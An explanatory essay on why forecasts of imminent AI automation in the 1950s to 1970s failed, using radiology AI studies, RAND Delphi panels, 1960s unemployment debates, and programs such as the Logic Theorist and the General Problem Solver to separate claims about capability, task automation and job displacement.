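# Why early predictions of imminent automation failed, and how to tell whether the present wave of AI is different

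## What a prediction of automation claims

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as proving a theorem or diagnosing an illness. Its researchers have made forecasts about human work for almost as long as the field has existed. Some of them, including Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky in the 1950s and 1960s, predicted that machines would match people within a generation, which did not happen. Similar forecasts are common again, and many of the people making them think the technology is now different. Whether they are right depends partly on the machines and partly on what "automation" means, because the word covers several claims, and some can be true while others are false.

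### Kinds of program, and a short history

A symbolic program manipulates symbols by rules that people wrote. A program for reading chest X-rays might have a rule that a white patch at the base of one lung, in a patient with a fever, suggests pneumonia, and it would chain many such rules together to reach a conclusion. Most AI research of the 1960s took this approach, as did the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which each applied rules collected from specialists to one narrow problem. Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense, is an extreme case. It had 24.5 million rules by 2017, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

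Machine learning replaces hand-written rules with values fitted to examples. The programmer sets up a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, often a neural network, which passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic units. For each X-ray in training, the program computes a probability of pneumonia, compares it with the image's label, and shifts the values slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Nobody writes down what pneumonia looks like, so what the network detects depends on the images and labels used in training.

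A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next fragment of a passage. Its developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. An agent is a large language model with access to tools such as a web browser or a command line. It picks an action, receives the result and picks another, so it can work through a job with many steps. Researchers compare systems using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule.

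Artificial intelligence took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. The American and British governments funded the optimistic research that followed, then cut their funding in the 1970s, in what people later called the first AI winter. Expert systems brought funding back in the early 1980s, and a second winter came when their market crashed at the end of the decade. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2012 a neural network, AlexNet, won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its error rate was 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. Susskind (2026) recounts in *Economics and Artificial Intelligence* that by 2015 the winning system labelled the pictures more accurately than people did. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release, by February 2023,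 and rival language models soon followed. Most of the argument in 2026 is about language models like these and the agents that developers build from them.

### Four claims

Someone who says that a machine will automate a piece of work may be claiming any of the following.

- Demonstration: a machine can do it under conditions that its builders chose.
- Unseen cases: it can also do it on cases that its builders did not choose and that differ from the ones they used.
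- Task automation: it does the work reliably and cheaply enough to replace the person who did it.
- Displacement: workers lose jobs or hours as a result.

Demonstrations and results on unseen cases are both evidence of capability, meaning what a machine can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for work. No claim on the list follows from the one above it, and each generally requires more evidence than the last. Reading medical scans is a good example of all four claims because researchers have studied it at every stage.

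### Reading a scan

The demonstration came in 2017. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, trained a neural network of 121 layers on 98,637 chest X-rays and compared it with four practising radiologists on 420 others. They used the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of positive calls that are correct) with recall R (the share of true cases that the reader finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

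The network scored 0.435 and the radiologists 0.387 on average, although the best of the four radiologists scored 0.442. The network's lead over the average was only just statistically significant, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.005 to 0.084. The scores measure how well each reader agreed with the others, not with a confirmed diagnosis, because the researchers took each of the other readers' labels as the truth in turn. The conditions also suited the network, since the radiologists worked without the patient's history or a side view of the chest, both of which can matter to the diagnosis.

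The 420 images were unseen cases in the sense that no patient appeared in both the training and the test set, but every image came from the same collection, at the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the network and tested it across hospitals. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the network ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. A network trained on X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York scored 0.931 on new images from those two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

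About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2 per cent at the NIH, and a network could identify the hospital from the image alone more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without examining their lungs, scored 0.861. When Zech and colleagues scored the jointly trained network within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital does not help, it scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. So a good part of the 0.931 probably had little to do with pneumonia. Networks trained at one hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at home, but Indiana supplied only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the margin of error is wide.

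More recent work suggests that the problem is common but not universal. Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of a top-ranked model*, cite a review in which 81 per cent of algorithms did worse on outside data. Their own test had a better result. A program that had come second in a 2020 competition to find blood clots in the lungs reached an AUC of 0.94 on 1,038 patients in Dresden. Of the 511 patients with clots, it flagged everyone with a clot in a main artery but missed 100 whose clots were in smaller vessels. Five of its 17 apparent false alarms were real clots that the people labelling the scans had overlooked. How well the program works on unseen cases therefore depends on the cases, and a forecast that relies on its performance should specify them.

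The best evidence on task automation comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software marked suspicious areas and decided whether one radiologist or two should read each mammogram. Screening with the software caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it, with the same rate of false alarms. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more frequent. The reading workload fell by 44 per cent, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of such trials. This is strong evidence that software can take over much of the second reading, but the trial did not test whether it can take over the first, because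 a radiologist still looked at every image. Reported savings in workload range from about 38 to 63 per cent, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 meta-analysis, attributes the saving to the threshold that the operator sets.

A tool can be widely used without improving results. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, in Works in Progress, describes an older generation of mammography software that did well in trials in the 1990s. US regulators approved it in 1998, the public insurer Medicare paid radiologists extra for using it, and by 2010 it was assisting with about 74 per cent of American mammograms. But in a study of 43 clinics, the seven that adopted it carried out 20 per cent more biopsies and found no more cancer. Medicare dropped the extra payment in 2018.

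Some software reads images with no specialist involved. Sánchez describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which an autonomous program found 87.2 per cent of cases of diabetic eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of the people without it. Regulators allow this kind of use only under tight conditions. IDx-DR, one of the few autonomous products with US clearance, may examine only adults with no earlier diagnosis of the disease, and must refer the patient onward if the photographs are poor. Using such software also involves costs beyond its price. Works in Progress reports that malpractice insurers now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed.

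A capable machine may also turn out not to be very useful. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. It used written cases and GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. The model alone scored 92 per cent, doctors who could consult it scored 76 per cent, and doctors who could not scored 74 per cent. One trial with an old model is limited evidence, but it shows that a model can score well on a test without much improving the work of the people who use it.

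The remaining claim is displacement. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent in ten years, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer, quoted in Fortune (2026). Yet radiology has by far the most AI products of any medical field, with 1,041 of the 1,357 AI devices approved in the US (Eadicicco, 2026, *This job has become the ultimate case study*). *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that headcount is the wrong measure, because the supply of radiologists is artificially limited and a fall in demand would show up in their pay. The objection is sound in principle, but pay has risen too, to an average of $520,000 in 2025, which Works in Progress puts at over 48 per cent above the 2015 level.

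The same post reports that patients could legally buy none of ten AI radiology products sampled at random. If so, radiologists have kept their jobs partly because of medical law, and their case may be a poor guide to occupations with fewer legal barriers. Counts of existing workers could also miss some displacement. Patrick O'Donnell and Jones (2026) suggest in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that AI may be removing the routine work on which beginners learn. They run training programmes and give no figures for the effect, so this is best treated as a hypothesis.

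### Two ways for a forecast to fail

A forecast of automation can fail because the predicted capability never arrives, or because it arrives and the jobs remain. The forecasts of the 1960s mostly failed for the first reason. Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists is the standard example of the second, because radiologists' jobs remained after the technology improved.

A prediction of automation can fail because the capability does not arrive, perhaps because the forecaster underrated the difficulty of the task or expected too much from a demonstration. If the capability arrives but the jobs stay, the forecaster may have been right about the technology but wrong about its effect on work. A 2012 study of three hospitals, which Works in Progress cites, found that radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. One reader of the article objected that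 the total included meals, as well as procedures that many radiologists never perform. The share must be higher for someone who mainly reads scans. Lower costs can also lead doctors to order more scans.

Real cases can blur the distinction between what machines can do and whether people lose their jobs. Radiologists kept their jobs partly because the software itself fell short, often performing worse outside the hospital where it was developed. Still, the distinction matters when people use the past as evidence. The fact that radiologists are still busy is a reason to doubt a forecast of mass unemployment, but a much weaker reason to doubt a forecast of what machines will be able to do.

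Sceptics have made errors about capability too. Susskind points out that leading economists believed until fairly recently that machines could not readily take over driving a car, making a medical diagnosis or identifying a bird at a glimpse. In his account, they wrongly assumed that a machine would have to copy human reasoning to do these things. He concludes that all three tasks can now be automated. His conclusion about diagnosis is easier to defend as a claim about capability than as one about task automation.

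### What "different in kind" would have to mean

People who expect rapid automation often respond to the record of failed forecasts by saying that present systems are different in kind, which is too vague to test. Language models do work differently from symbolic programs, but a difference in mechanism does not show how well a machine does a task. Deep Blue won at chess by evaluating hundreds of millions of positions a second, which no human player does. To make the claim testable, its proponents have to name something that present systems do, state the conditions, and specify a result that would count against it. They should also specify whether that result bears on capability, task automation or displacement.

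Even then, the result has to separate the present wave from the earlier ones. Suppose D is the hypothesis that the present wave really is different, and H the hypothesis that it is another round of the same thing. A test result E should shift the odds between them by the factor

P(E | D) / P(E | H)

The programs of the 1960s and the expert systems of the 1980s are the best available guide to the denominator of this fraction, because we know how those waves ended. If they would also have passed the test, the factor is close to 1, and passing is weak evidence, however impressive it looks.

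Several popular tests do badly by this standard. Learning from data does not set present systems apart, because the perceptron, a machine the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the 1950s, also learned. In 1958 he told the *New York Times* that it would think as the human brain does. Heavy investment and paying customers do not distinguish the present wave either. Governments funded the early research generously, and expert systems had both investors and customers before their market crashed.

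Breadth looks like a more promising test. Expert systems were narrow by design, and as late as 2021 IEEE Spectrum described deep-learning systems as unable to carry their abilities from one task to another. A single program that could handle many kinds of problems it wasn't prepared for would be something new, provided the problems really were new to it. But the test has to concern what programs did rather than what their developers expected, because Allen Newell and Herbert Simon also believed that broad intelligence would come once a symbolic system held enough facts. Hardly anyone can run the old programs on a modern benchmark, so their breadth has to be assessed from published descriptions, and some of the verdicts will be matters of judgement.

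## What was forecast between 1957 and 1973

The forecasts are easier to assess than the old programs because they are in print and many give a year, but most people know them only as single sentences without the surrounding text. In a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of them to their original sources. He concluded that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers commonly exaggerate some of the best-known examples. Judging whether a forecast failed therefore requires checking its original wording.

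### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk, written with Allen Newell, on the future of operations research, which uses mathematics to plan things like factory schedules. The journal *Operations Research* published it in early 1958, and the blog Conversable Economist reproduces long extracts.

Simon and Newell called a problem well-structured if someone can state it explicitly and in numbers, and then solve it with a known and practicable calculation. Most of what executives decide is not like this. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy is searching for words, and nobody has a formula for the quality of a school system. Simon argued that computers were about to move into this territory by using heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing an answer. His evidence included a program that found proofs in logic, one that learned to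 tell the letter O from the letter A, one that designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, and one that composed music in the style of Palestrina. He warned his audience that there were still very few such programs. Given the speed of progress, though, he was willing to predict that within ten years:

- a digital computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
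- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

He added that in "a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind, a forecast of human-level AI with no date.

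Of the four predictions, only the one about chess can be checked without subjective judgment. It failed in 1967, thirty years before Deep Blue's victory. The others depend on opinions about what is important or beautiful, but they are hard to defend even on a generous reading. By 1967, no computer had found a theorem that mathematicians considered important, critics had not accepted computer music in the way Simon described, and most psychologists still did not write their theories as programs.

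Simon and Newell's choice of chess made more sense at the time than it may seem to now. Muehlhauser quotes a later history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who recalled that the first AI researchers expected to learn the principles behind all intelligent behaviour from chess. If they had been right, a champion chess program would have been close to a general problem solver. This assumption also explains why they expected such different abilities to arrive at roughly the same time.

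### Any work a man can do

In his most quoted forecast, from 1960, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would have the technological capability to do any work that a man can do. The surrounding passage is about which jobs people would keep, though the forecast on its own sounds like a prediction that nobody would have a job by 1980.

Simon expected comparative advantage to determine which work went to machines and which to people. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or clear two plots of rough ground, while a person can process 10 invoices or clear one plot. The machine is faster at both, but clearing a plot takes it away from 50 invoices and takes a person away from only 10. As long as there are too few machines to do everything, it makes sense to use them for the invoices and have people clear the ground.

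On this basis, Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in work that requires dealing flexibly with rough surroundings. His examples included some manual work, driving earth-moving equipment, and some kinds of non-routine problem solving and face-to-face services. He thought people in organisations would spend somewhat less time doing the daily work and somewhat more maintaining the system that did it.

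Muehlhauser takes the passage as a reason to doubt that Simon had human-level AI in mind. This seems only partly convincing, because comparative advantage applies even when machines are better at everything, as in the example. Simon could consistently have expected both human-level machines and plenty of work for people. The passage greatly weakens the claim about displacement but barely weakens the claim about capability. That second claim was wrong, because the machines of 1980 could not do most human work at any price.

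The doctrine implies that there is useful work for people to do, but not that the work pays well. In the example, an hour of a person's clearing is worth at most half an hour of machine time, so if machines became very cheap, the wage would fall with them. Simon's forecast about occupations would still have been right in that case, even though workers would have earned less.

### Good and Minsky

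I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, forecast something beyond human-level AI. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. He expected an "explosion" to follow, because people could give such a machine the job of designing a better one. Muehlhauser collected four of his dates:

- In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. This was conditional on its happening within a century, which he thought more likely than not.
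- In 1962 he guessed 1978 for the explosion, at a cost of 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or anywhere from about $50 million to $5 billion.
- In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century.
- In 1970 he gave a date of about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

Good was unusual in giving ranges for his guesses, which makes the misses easier to see, since even the latest of these ranges ended in 2004. To his credit, he also revised his estimate, but after eight years of research he thought the event was further away than before. He put it 16 years away in 1962 and 24 years away in 1970.

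Marvin Minsky, who helped found the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was more careful in 1961 than his reputation suggests. He wrote only that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 and died in 2016, so the statement allowed for half a century. His 1967 forecast was much stronger. He was convinced that within a generation few parts of the intellect would remain outside the machine's realm, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, and the forecast failed.

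### The quotation in Life

The most extreme forecast of the period is attributed to Minsky, who probably never made it. In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky reportedly added that it would reach genius level within months. Darrach wrote that other researchers found this a little hopeful and asked for 15 years.

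Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997 he called it "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said the article described demonstrations that never took place and contained many imaginary quotations. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from earth, but it could barely negotiate a straight corridor, according to Daniel Crevier's history of AI, which Muehlhauser cites.

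Minsky's denial also has a weakness. He later said that in those years he had shared the view of John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing this range is from 1981, and the range doesn't fit well with his confident 1967 forecast. Minsky's memory of what he believed in 1970 may therefore be unreliable, though that does little to make Darrach more credible. The reasonable course is to drop the quotation from the list, since the case that Minsky was overoptimistic can rest on the 1967 forecast, which he published himself.

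### RAND's automation panel

Forecasts by famous individuals are a biased sample because people remember the boldest ones, so group forecasts are a useful check. Gordon and Helmer (1964), working for the Californian research institute RAND, asked six panels about the next fifty years for their *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. One panel covered automation. Of the about 150 people they approached, 82 took part, including 35 RAND staff and the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke.

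Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires and never meet. The panellists first suggested developments that might occur, then spread their probabilities for each one over a set of future periods. From these probabilities, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each panellist gave the development an even chance. In later rounds the panellists saw a summary of the group's answers, and anyone far from the majority had to give reasons. There were four rounds, about two months apart, with 14 or 15 answers per panel in an average round. The published figures are the median year and the two quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers.

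The clearest forecast of machine intelligence was for a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. The panel's median date was 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000. One minority thought it would take less than 20 years because it expected researchers to have solved general pattern recognition by then.

The panel's narrow range of answers around 1990 after four rounds calls for caution, because panellists can agree without knowing the answer. Helmer (1967), in *Analysis of the Future*, used this item to explain the method and suggested that convincing arguments had probably drawn the answers together. The original report shows that the question had also changed. It first asked about computers becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the panel answered "never". After Gordon and Helmer replaced this with the IQ test, the median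 was 1995 and the quartiles were 1985 and 2025. They then added that "comprehend" meant only the ability to respond to printed questions, and the answers narrowed again. Some of the agreement must therefore have come from an easier and clearer question. Helmer also acknowledged that making people defend extreme answers led those without strong convictions to move towards the median.

Across all the panels in the 1964 report, the gap between the quartiles was about as long as the wait until the median date, and a third of that gap fell before the median. For an event with a median date of 1990, this would give quartiles of about 1981 and 2007. The automation panel's range for the IQ machine was narrower, so the panel was more confident than usual. The year by which panellists felt 90 per cent sure of an event was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year for even odds, which would be about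 2011 for the IQ machine. Well-calibrated forecasters should see about half of their events arrive after the median date, so the machine's failure to arrive by 1990 is weaker evidence against the panel than its failure to arrive by 2000, the upper quartile.

Gordon and Helmer ranked 25 developments by median date and stated exact medians for several of them in the text. Automatic tracking of all aircraft ranked second, at 1974, and automatic decision making in management ranked twelfth, at 1979. Two forecasts more relevant here ranked between them: a translator with correct grammar, and automation of office work and services that would displace 25 per cent of the then-current work force. Automated interpretation of medical symptoms and widespread use of household robots both had median dates between 1979 and 1990. Automated highways and car autopilots ranked after the IQ machine and before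 a direct link between brain and computer, which puts them between 1990 and 2010.

The panel did better with machines that store and look things up. For example, it expected automated retrieval of legal information between 1974 and 1979, and Lexis, a commercial service for searching legal texts, opened in 1973. It made its large errors on tasks that require a machine to understand language or act in an ordinary room. Translation met an early setback in 1966, when an official US committee found no machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any, and the government cancelled its funding for such projects.

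Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short RAND retrospective, counts automated translators among the predictions that came true. That is fair as of 2020, but the panel expected them to arrive about forty years earlier. Ignoring that date makes the test too lenient, because a forecast with no deadline can hardly fail.

### What other researchers expected

The earliest known survey of AI researchers on the subject suggests that the famous optimists were not typical by the end of the period. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Muehlhauser reports that 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said in more than 50 years. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

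So nearly three quarters of them did not expect human-level AI before 1992. The median falls in the middle group. If the answers in that group were spread evenly over its 30 years, the median would be about 42 years away, in 2014. This is a rough figure, and Michie seems not to have asked how confident people were. The same people might have been more hopeful in 1965, since by 1972 many of them knew how hard the problems were.

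Some earlier forecasts were also cautious. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote that people would go on setting the goals and judging the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines to do much thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to be useful for perhaps 15 years before machines could manage alone, but said the 15 might be 10 or 500. His forecast did not clearly fail, but its range was so wide that it is hard to see what could have proved it wrong.

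The table lists the main dated forecasts, except the quotation in *Life*. Where the original gave a length of time, the due date is counted from the year of the forecast.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Position at the due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: computer is world chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | Not reached; a computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell: computer proves an important new theorem | 1957 | 1967 | Not reached |
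| Simon and Newell: critics accept computer music as having considerable aesthetic value | 1957 | 1967 | Not reached, though the test is vague |
| Simon and Newell: most psychological theories are programs or statements about them | 1957 | 1967 | Not reached; some were |
| Good: a really useful artificial brain | 1959 | 1972–1989 | Not reached |
| Simon: machines capable of any human work | 1960 | 1980 | Not reached |
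| Good: intelligence explosion | 1962 | 1978 | Not reached |
| RAND panel: translator with correct grammar | 1964 | 1974–1979 | Not reached for general text |
| RAND panel: office and service automation displaces 25% of the work force | 1964 | 1974–1979 | Not reached; office employment grew |
| RAND panel: automated interpretation of medical symptoms | 1964 | 1979–1990 | Partly reached, by expert systems in narrow fields |
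| RAND panel: widespread household robots | 1964 | 1979–1990 | Not reached |
| RAND panel: machine scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1964 | 1990 (quartiles 1984–2000) | Not reached by 1990 or 2000 |
| RAND panel: automated highways and car autopilots | 1964 | 1990–2010 | Prototypes only |
| Good: ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | 1965 | 2000 | Not reached |
| Minsky: artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | 1967 | 1992–1997 | Not reached |
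| Good: ultraintelligent machine | 1970 | 1984–2004 | Not reached |
| Michie's survey: adult human level, the earliest 27% of answers | 1972 | 1992 | Not reached |

The table contains far fewer than 17 separate errors of judgement, because Good appears four times and Simon, Newell and Minsky knew each other's work well. Many of the forecasts also rest on the same belief, that a method which worked on small formal problems would soon work on large informal ones. Even so, nearly all the errors are in the same direction. If the forecasters had simply been uncertain, some of these machines should have arrived earlier than forecast.

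### The alarm over jobs

Many people in the 1960s expected automation to abolish work, and not all of them got the idea from AI researchers. Factories were installing automatic controls, and US unemployment had reached 6.7 per cent in 1961. According to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020), Francis Sayre, the dean of Washington Cathedral, worried more about automation than nuclear war. Optimists such as the media theorist Marshall McLuhan were just as sure that a revolution was coming. He wrote in 1964 that people now only had to name and program a process for a machine to carry it out.

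Almost all the members of RAND's automation panel thought that unemployment from automation was a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheavals, although the majority believed that suitable measures would prevent the worst. They rated creating new kinds of employment as the most effective and desirable remedy, and retraining as the most likely. They rated a 20 per cent cut in the working week lower and opposed laws to protect household and service jobs from machines. Gordon and Helmer went further than most of the panel in their own comments, writing that the new economy might need only the ablest people to manage it and that earning a living might become a privilege. One participant in the study rejected the premise: "There is no relation between level of technology and level of employment."

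In March 1964 a group of academics and activists sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They argued that computers combined with automatic machinery would give the country almost unlimited productive capacity while needing less and less human labour. Jobs would then no longer be a workable way to distribute income, so they asked for a guaranteed income for everyone.

The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress reached a different view in 1966. Its members accepted that machines destroyed particular jobs and that the people who held them could suffer badly. But they attributed high general unemployment mainly to demand for goods and services growing too slowly to employ everyone. Simon took a similar view that year in a reply to the economist Robert Heilbroner in the *New York Review of Books*. He argued that the world's economic problems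 in that generation and the next would be ones of scarcity, and that worry about automation distracted from them.

Employment figures soon supported the Commission and Simon. Unemployment fell from 5.2 per cent in 1964 to 3.8 per cent in 1966 and 3.5 per cent in 1969, while the number of Americans in work rose from about 66 million in 1961 to about 78 million in 1969.

How much of this was because the machines could not do the work, and how much because demand for labour grew? For small changes, the following holds by definition:

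growth in employment ≈ growth in output − growth in output per worker

Employment rose, so output must have grown faster than output per worker. Automation may have been slow, demand may have been strong, or both. Output per worker helps to tell which, since automation on the feared scale should have made it rise unusually fast. It grew by about 3 per cent a year in the 1960s, a healthy rate but similar to the rest of the post-war boom. So there was plenty of ordinary mechanisation but no sign of a sudden acceleration.

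The panel's forecast for office work was that a quarter of the work force would be displaced over 15 years. By the same arithmetic, producing the same output with the remaining workers would require output per worker to rise by about 1.9 per cent a year. Ordinary growth of nearly 3 per cent a year would let an economy make the same output with about a third fewer workers after 15 years. In practice, people bought more and employment grew. Even if the panel's forecast had come true, it could have caused mass unemployment only if demand had not grown or displaced workers had been unable to move to other jobs.

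The predictions failed for different reasons. People who read the unemployment of the early 1960s as the start of a jobless economy were mostly wrong about demand, because unemployment fell as spending rose, even though the factories kept their machines. The larger prediction, that hardly anyone would need to work, assumed machines that could replace people across most occupations. Nobody had built such machines by 1969, or by 1980, so the strong labour market of the 1960s is little evidence of what would have happened if they had existed. Simon was right that jobs would survive, but partly because the machines he expected were not built.

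## Why the reasoning programs did not scale

Several of the programs that made Simon, Newell and their colleagues optimistic were real achievements. The explanation for the failed forecasts must therefore be what happened when researchers tried longer problems and messier subjects.

### The Logic Theorist

Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956. It searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter, and its proof of theorem 2.85 was shorter than the one in the book.

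The theorems concern statements joined by "and", "or", "not" and "implies". The program's first proof by machine came on 9 August 1956, according to Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), a review of Newell's career. It was of theorem 2.01, which says that a statement is false if it implies its own denial:

(p → ¬p) → ¬p

One proof of this starts from the axiom (p ∨ p) → p, meaning that "p or p" implies p. Replacing p with ¬p gives (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p. Whitehead and Russell defined "A implies B" as shorthand for "not-A or B", so ¬p ∨ ¬p is the same as p → ¬p, and swapping one for the other gives the theorem.

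Checking these steps is easy, but someone has to find the right axiom and substitution. The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the target theorem. It looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that substitution would turn into the target. If it found none, it looked for one showing that some statement A implied the target, and then tried to prove A. It used rules of thumb to skip some candidates.

For its harder proofs, the Logic Theorist typically searched a tree of about 50 branches. In their 1971 article *Human Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell estimated that finding the same proofs by brute force would have meant examining so many possibilities that their number would have hundreds or thousands of digits. They concluded that intelligence lay in searching selectively, and that the speed of the computer hardly mattered. This explains much of their optimism, because rules of thumb seemed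 to have made an enormous search manageable. In *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957), Newell, Shaw and Simon presented the program as a way to learn how to solve other difficult problems, including playing chess, finding scientific laws in data and understanding English prose.

But the comparison with brute force was less favourable than it looks. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that proved all the theorems of this kind in *Principia*, more than 200 of them, in a few minutes of computing. Wang restated the logic so that each step broke a formula into simpler ones, which left almost nothing to search for, and his program didn't imitate people. The enormous number in Simon and Newell's estimate therefore depended on how the problem was set out. Their program had shown that rules of thumb could cope with that formulation, but not that the theorems themselves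 were that hard to prove.

Another success was Thomas Evans's 1964 program at MIT, which answered IQ-test questions of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these figures?" It described how A had to change to become B, then looked for an answer that differed from C in the same way. Minsky and Papert (1971) wrote in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* that it did as well as fifteen-year-olds on standard tests, but they acknowledged that it handled only one kind of problem and did not improve with experience. Still, the RAND panel's 1964 forecast of a machine with an IQ above 150 is easier to understand given that a program could already do part of the test.

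### The General Problem Solver

The Logic Theorist's methods were all specific to logic. In 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS), which kept the problem-solving procedure separate from the description of any particular task. In principle, a programmer could describe a new puzzle without changing the procedure. By the end of the 1960s, researchers had tried GPS on eleven kinds of task, from integrating formulas to working out how a monkey could reach some bananas.

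GPS's main method was means-ends analysis. It compared the current situation with the goal, picked the most important difference, and chose an action that would reduce it. If the action was not yet possible, GPS set a new goal of making it possible and applied the same method to that goal.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how the method works. Three discs, small, medium and large, are stacked on peg A with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move them all to peg C, one at a time, using peg B as needed and never putting a disc on a smaller one. The example below assumes the programmer has told GPS that the position of a larger disc matters more than that of a smaller one.

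1. All three discs are on the wrong peg. The large disc is the most important difference, so the action to aim for is moving it to C.
2. The medium and small discs are on top of it. The new goal is to get the medium disc out of the way, and it has to go to B because C must stay free.
3. The small disc is on top of the medium one, so it has to move first. B must stay free, so it goes to C. The medium disc then goes to B.
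4. The large disc is now clear, but the small disc is in its way on C. The small disc moves to B, on top of the medium one, and the large disc moves to C.
5. The medium disc is now the most important difference, with the small disc on top of it. The small disc goes to A, the medium disc to C, and the small disc to C.

This takes seven moves, the fewest possible. Simon and Newell pointed out that the four-disc version of the puzzle has only 3⁴ = 81 possible arrangements, yet it gives adults some trouble, and most people find five discs very difficult.

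### How much the programmer had already solved

GPS did well on this puzzle largely because of what the programmer told it. The programmer had to specify the possible positions, the legal moves, the features that counted as differences and their order of importance. If the small disc were ranked first, GPS would begin by moving it to C, and would then have to undo that move to make any progress with the others. Someone who realises that the large disc should be ranked first has already had the main insight needed to solve the puzzle.

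The choice of description also determines how much there is to search. In another puzzle that GPS solved, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. If the program tracks each person by name, six people and a boat can each be on either of two banks, which gives 2⁷ = 128 situations. If it only counts how many of each group are on the left bank and notes where the boat is, there are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32. Amarel used this puzzle in *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* to study how the formulation of a problem affects the efficiency of solving it. He thought researchers had to understand this relationship before they could design a program that chose a good formulation automatically.

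Simon and Newell gave a more extreme example, in which restating the problem makes search unnecessary. A tennis club holds a knockout tournament with 109 players and wants to pair them so that the tournament takes as few matches as possible. There are far too many possible draws to search through. But every match eliminates exactly one player, and 108 must be eliminated, so every draw takes 108 matches.

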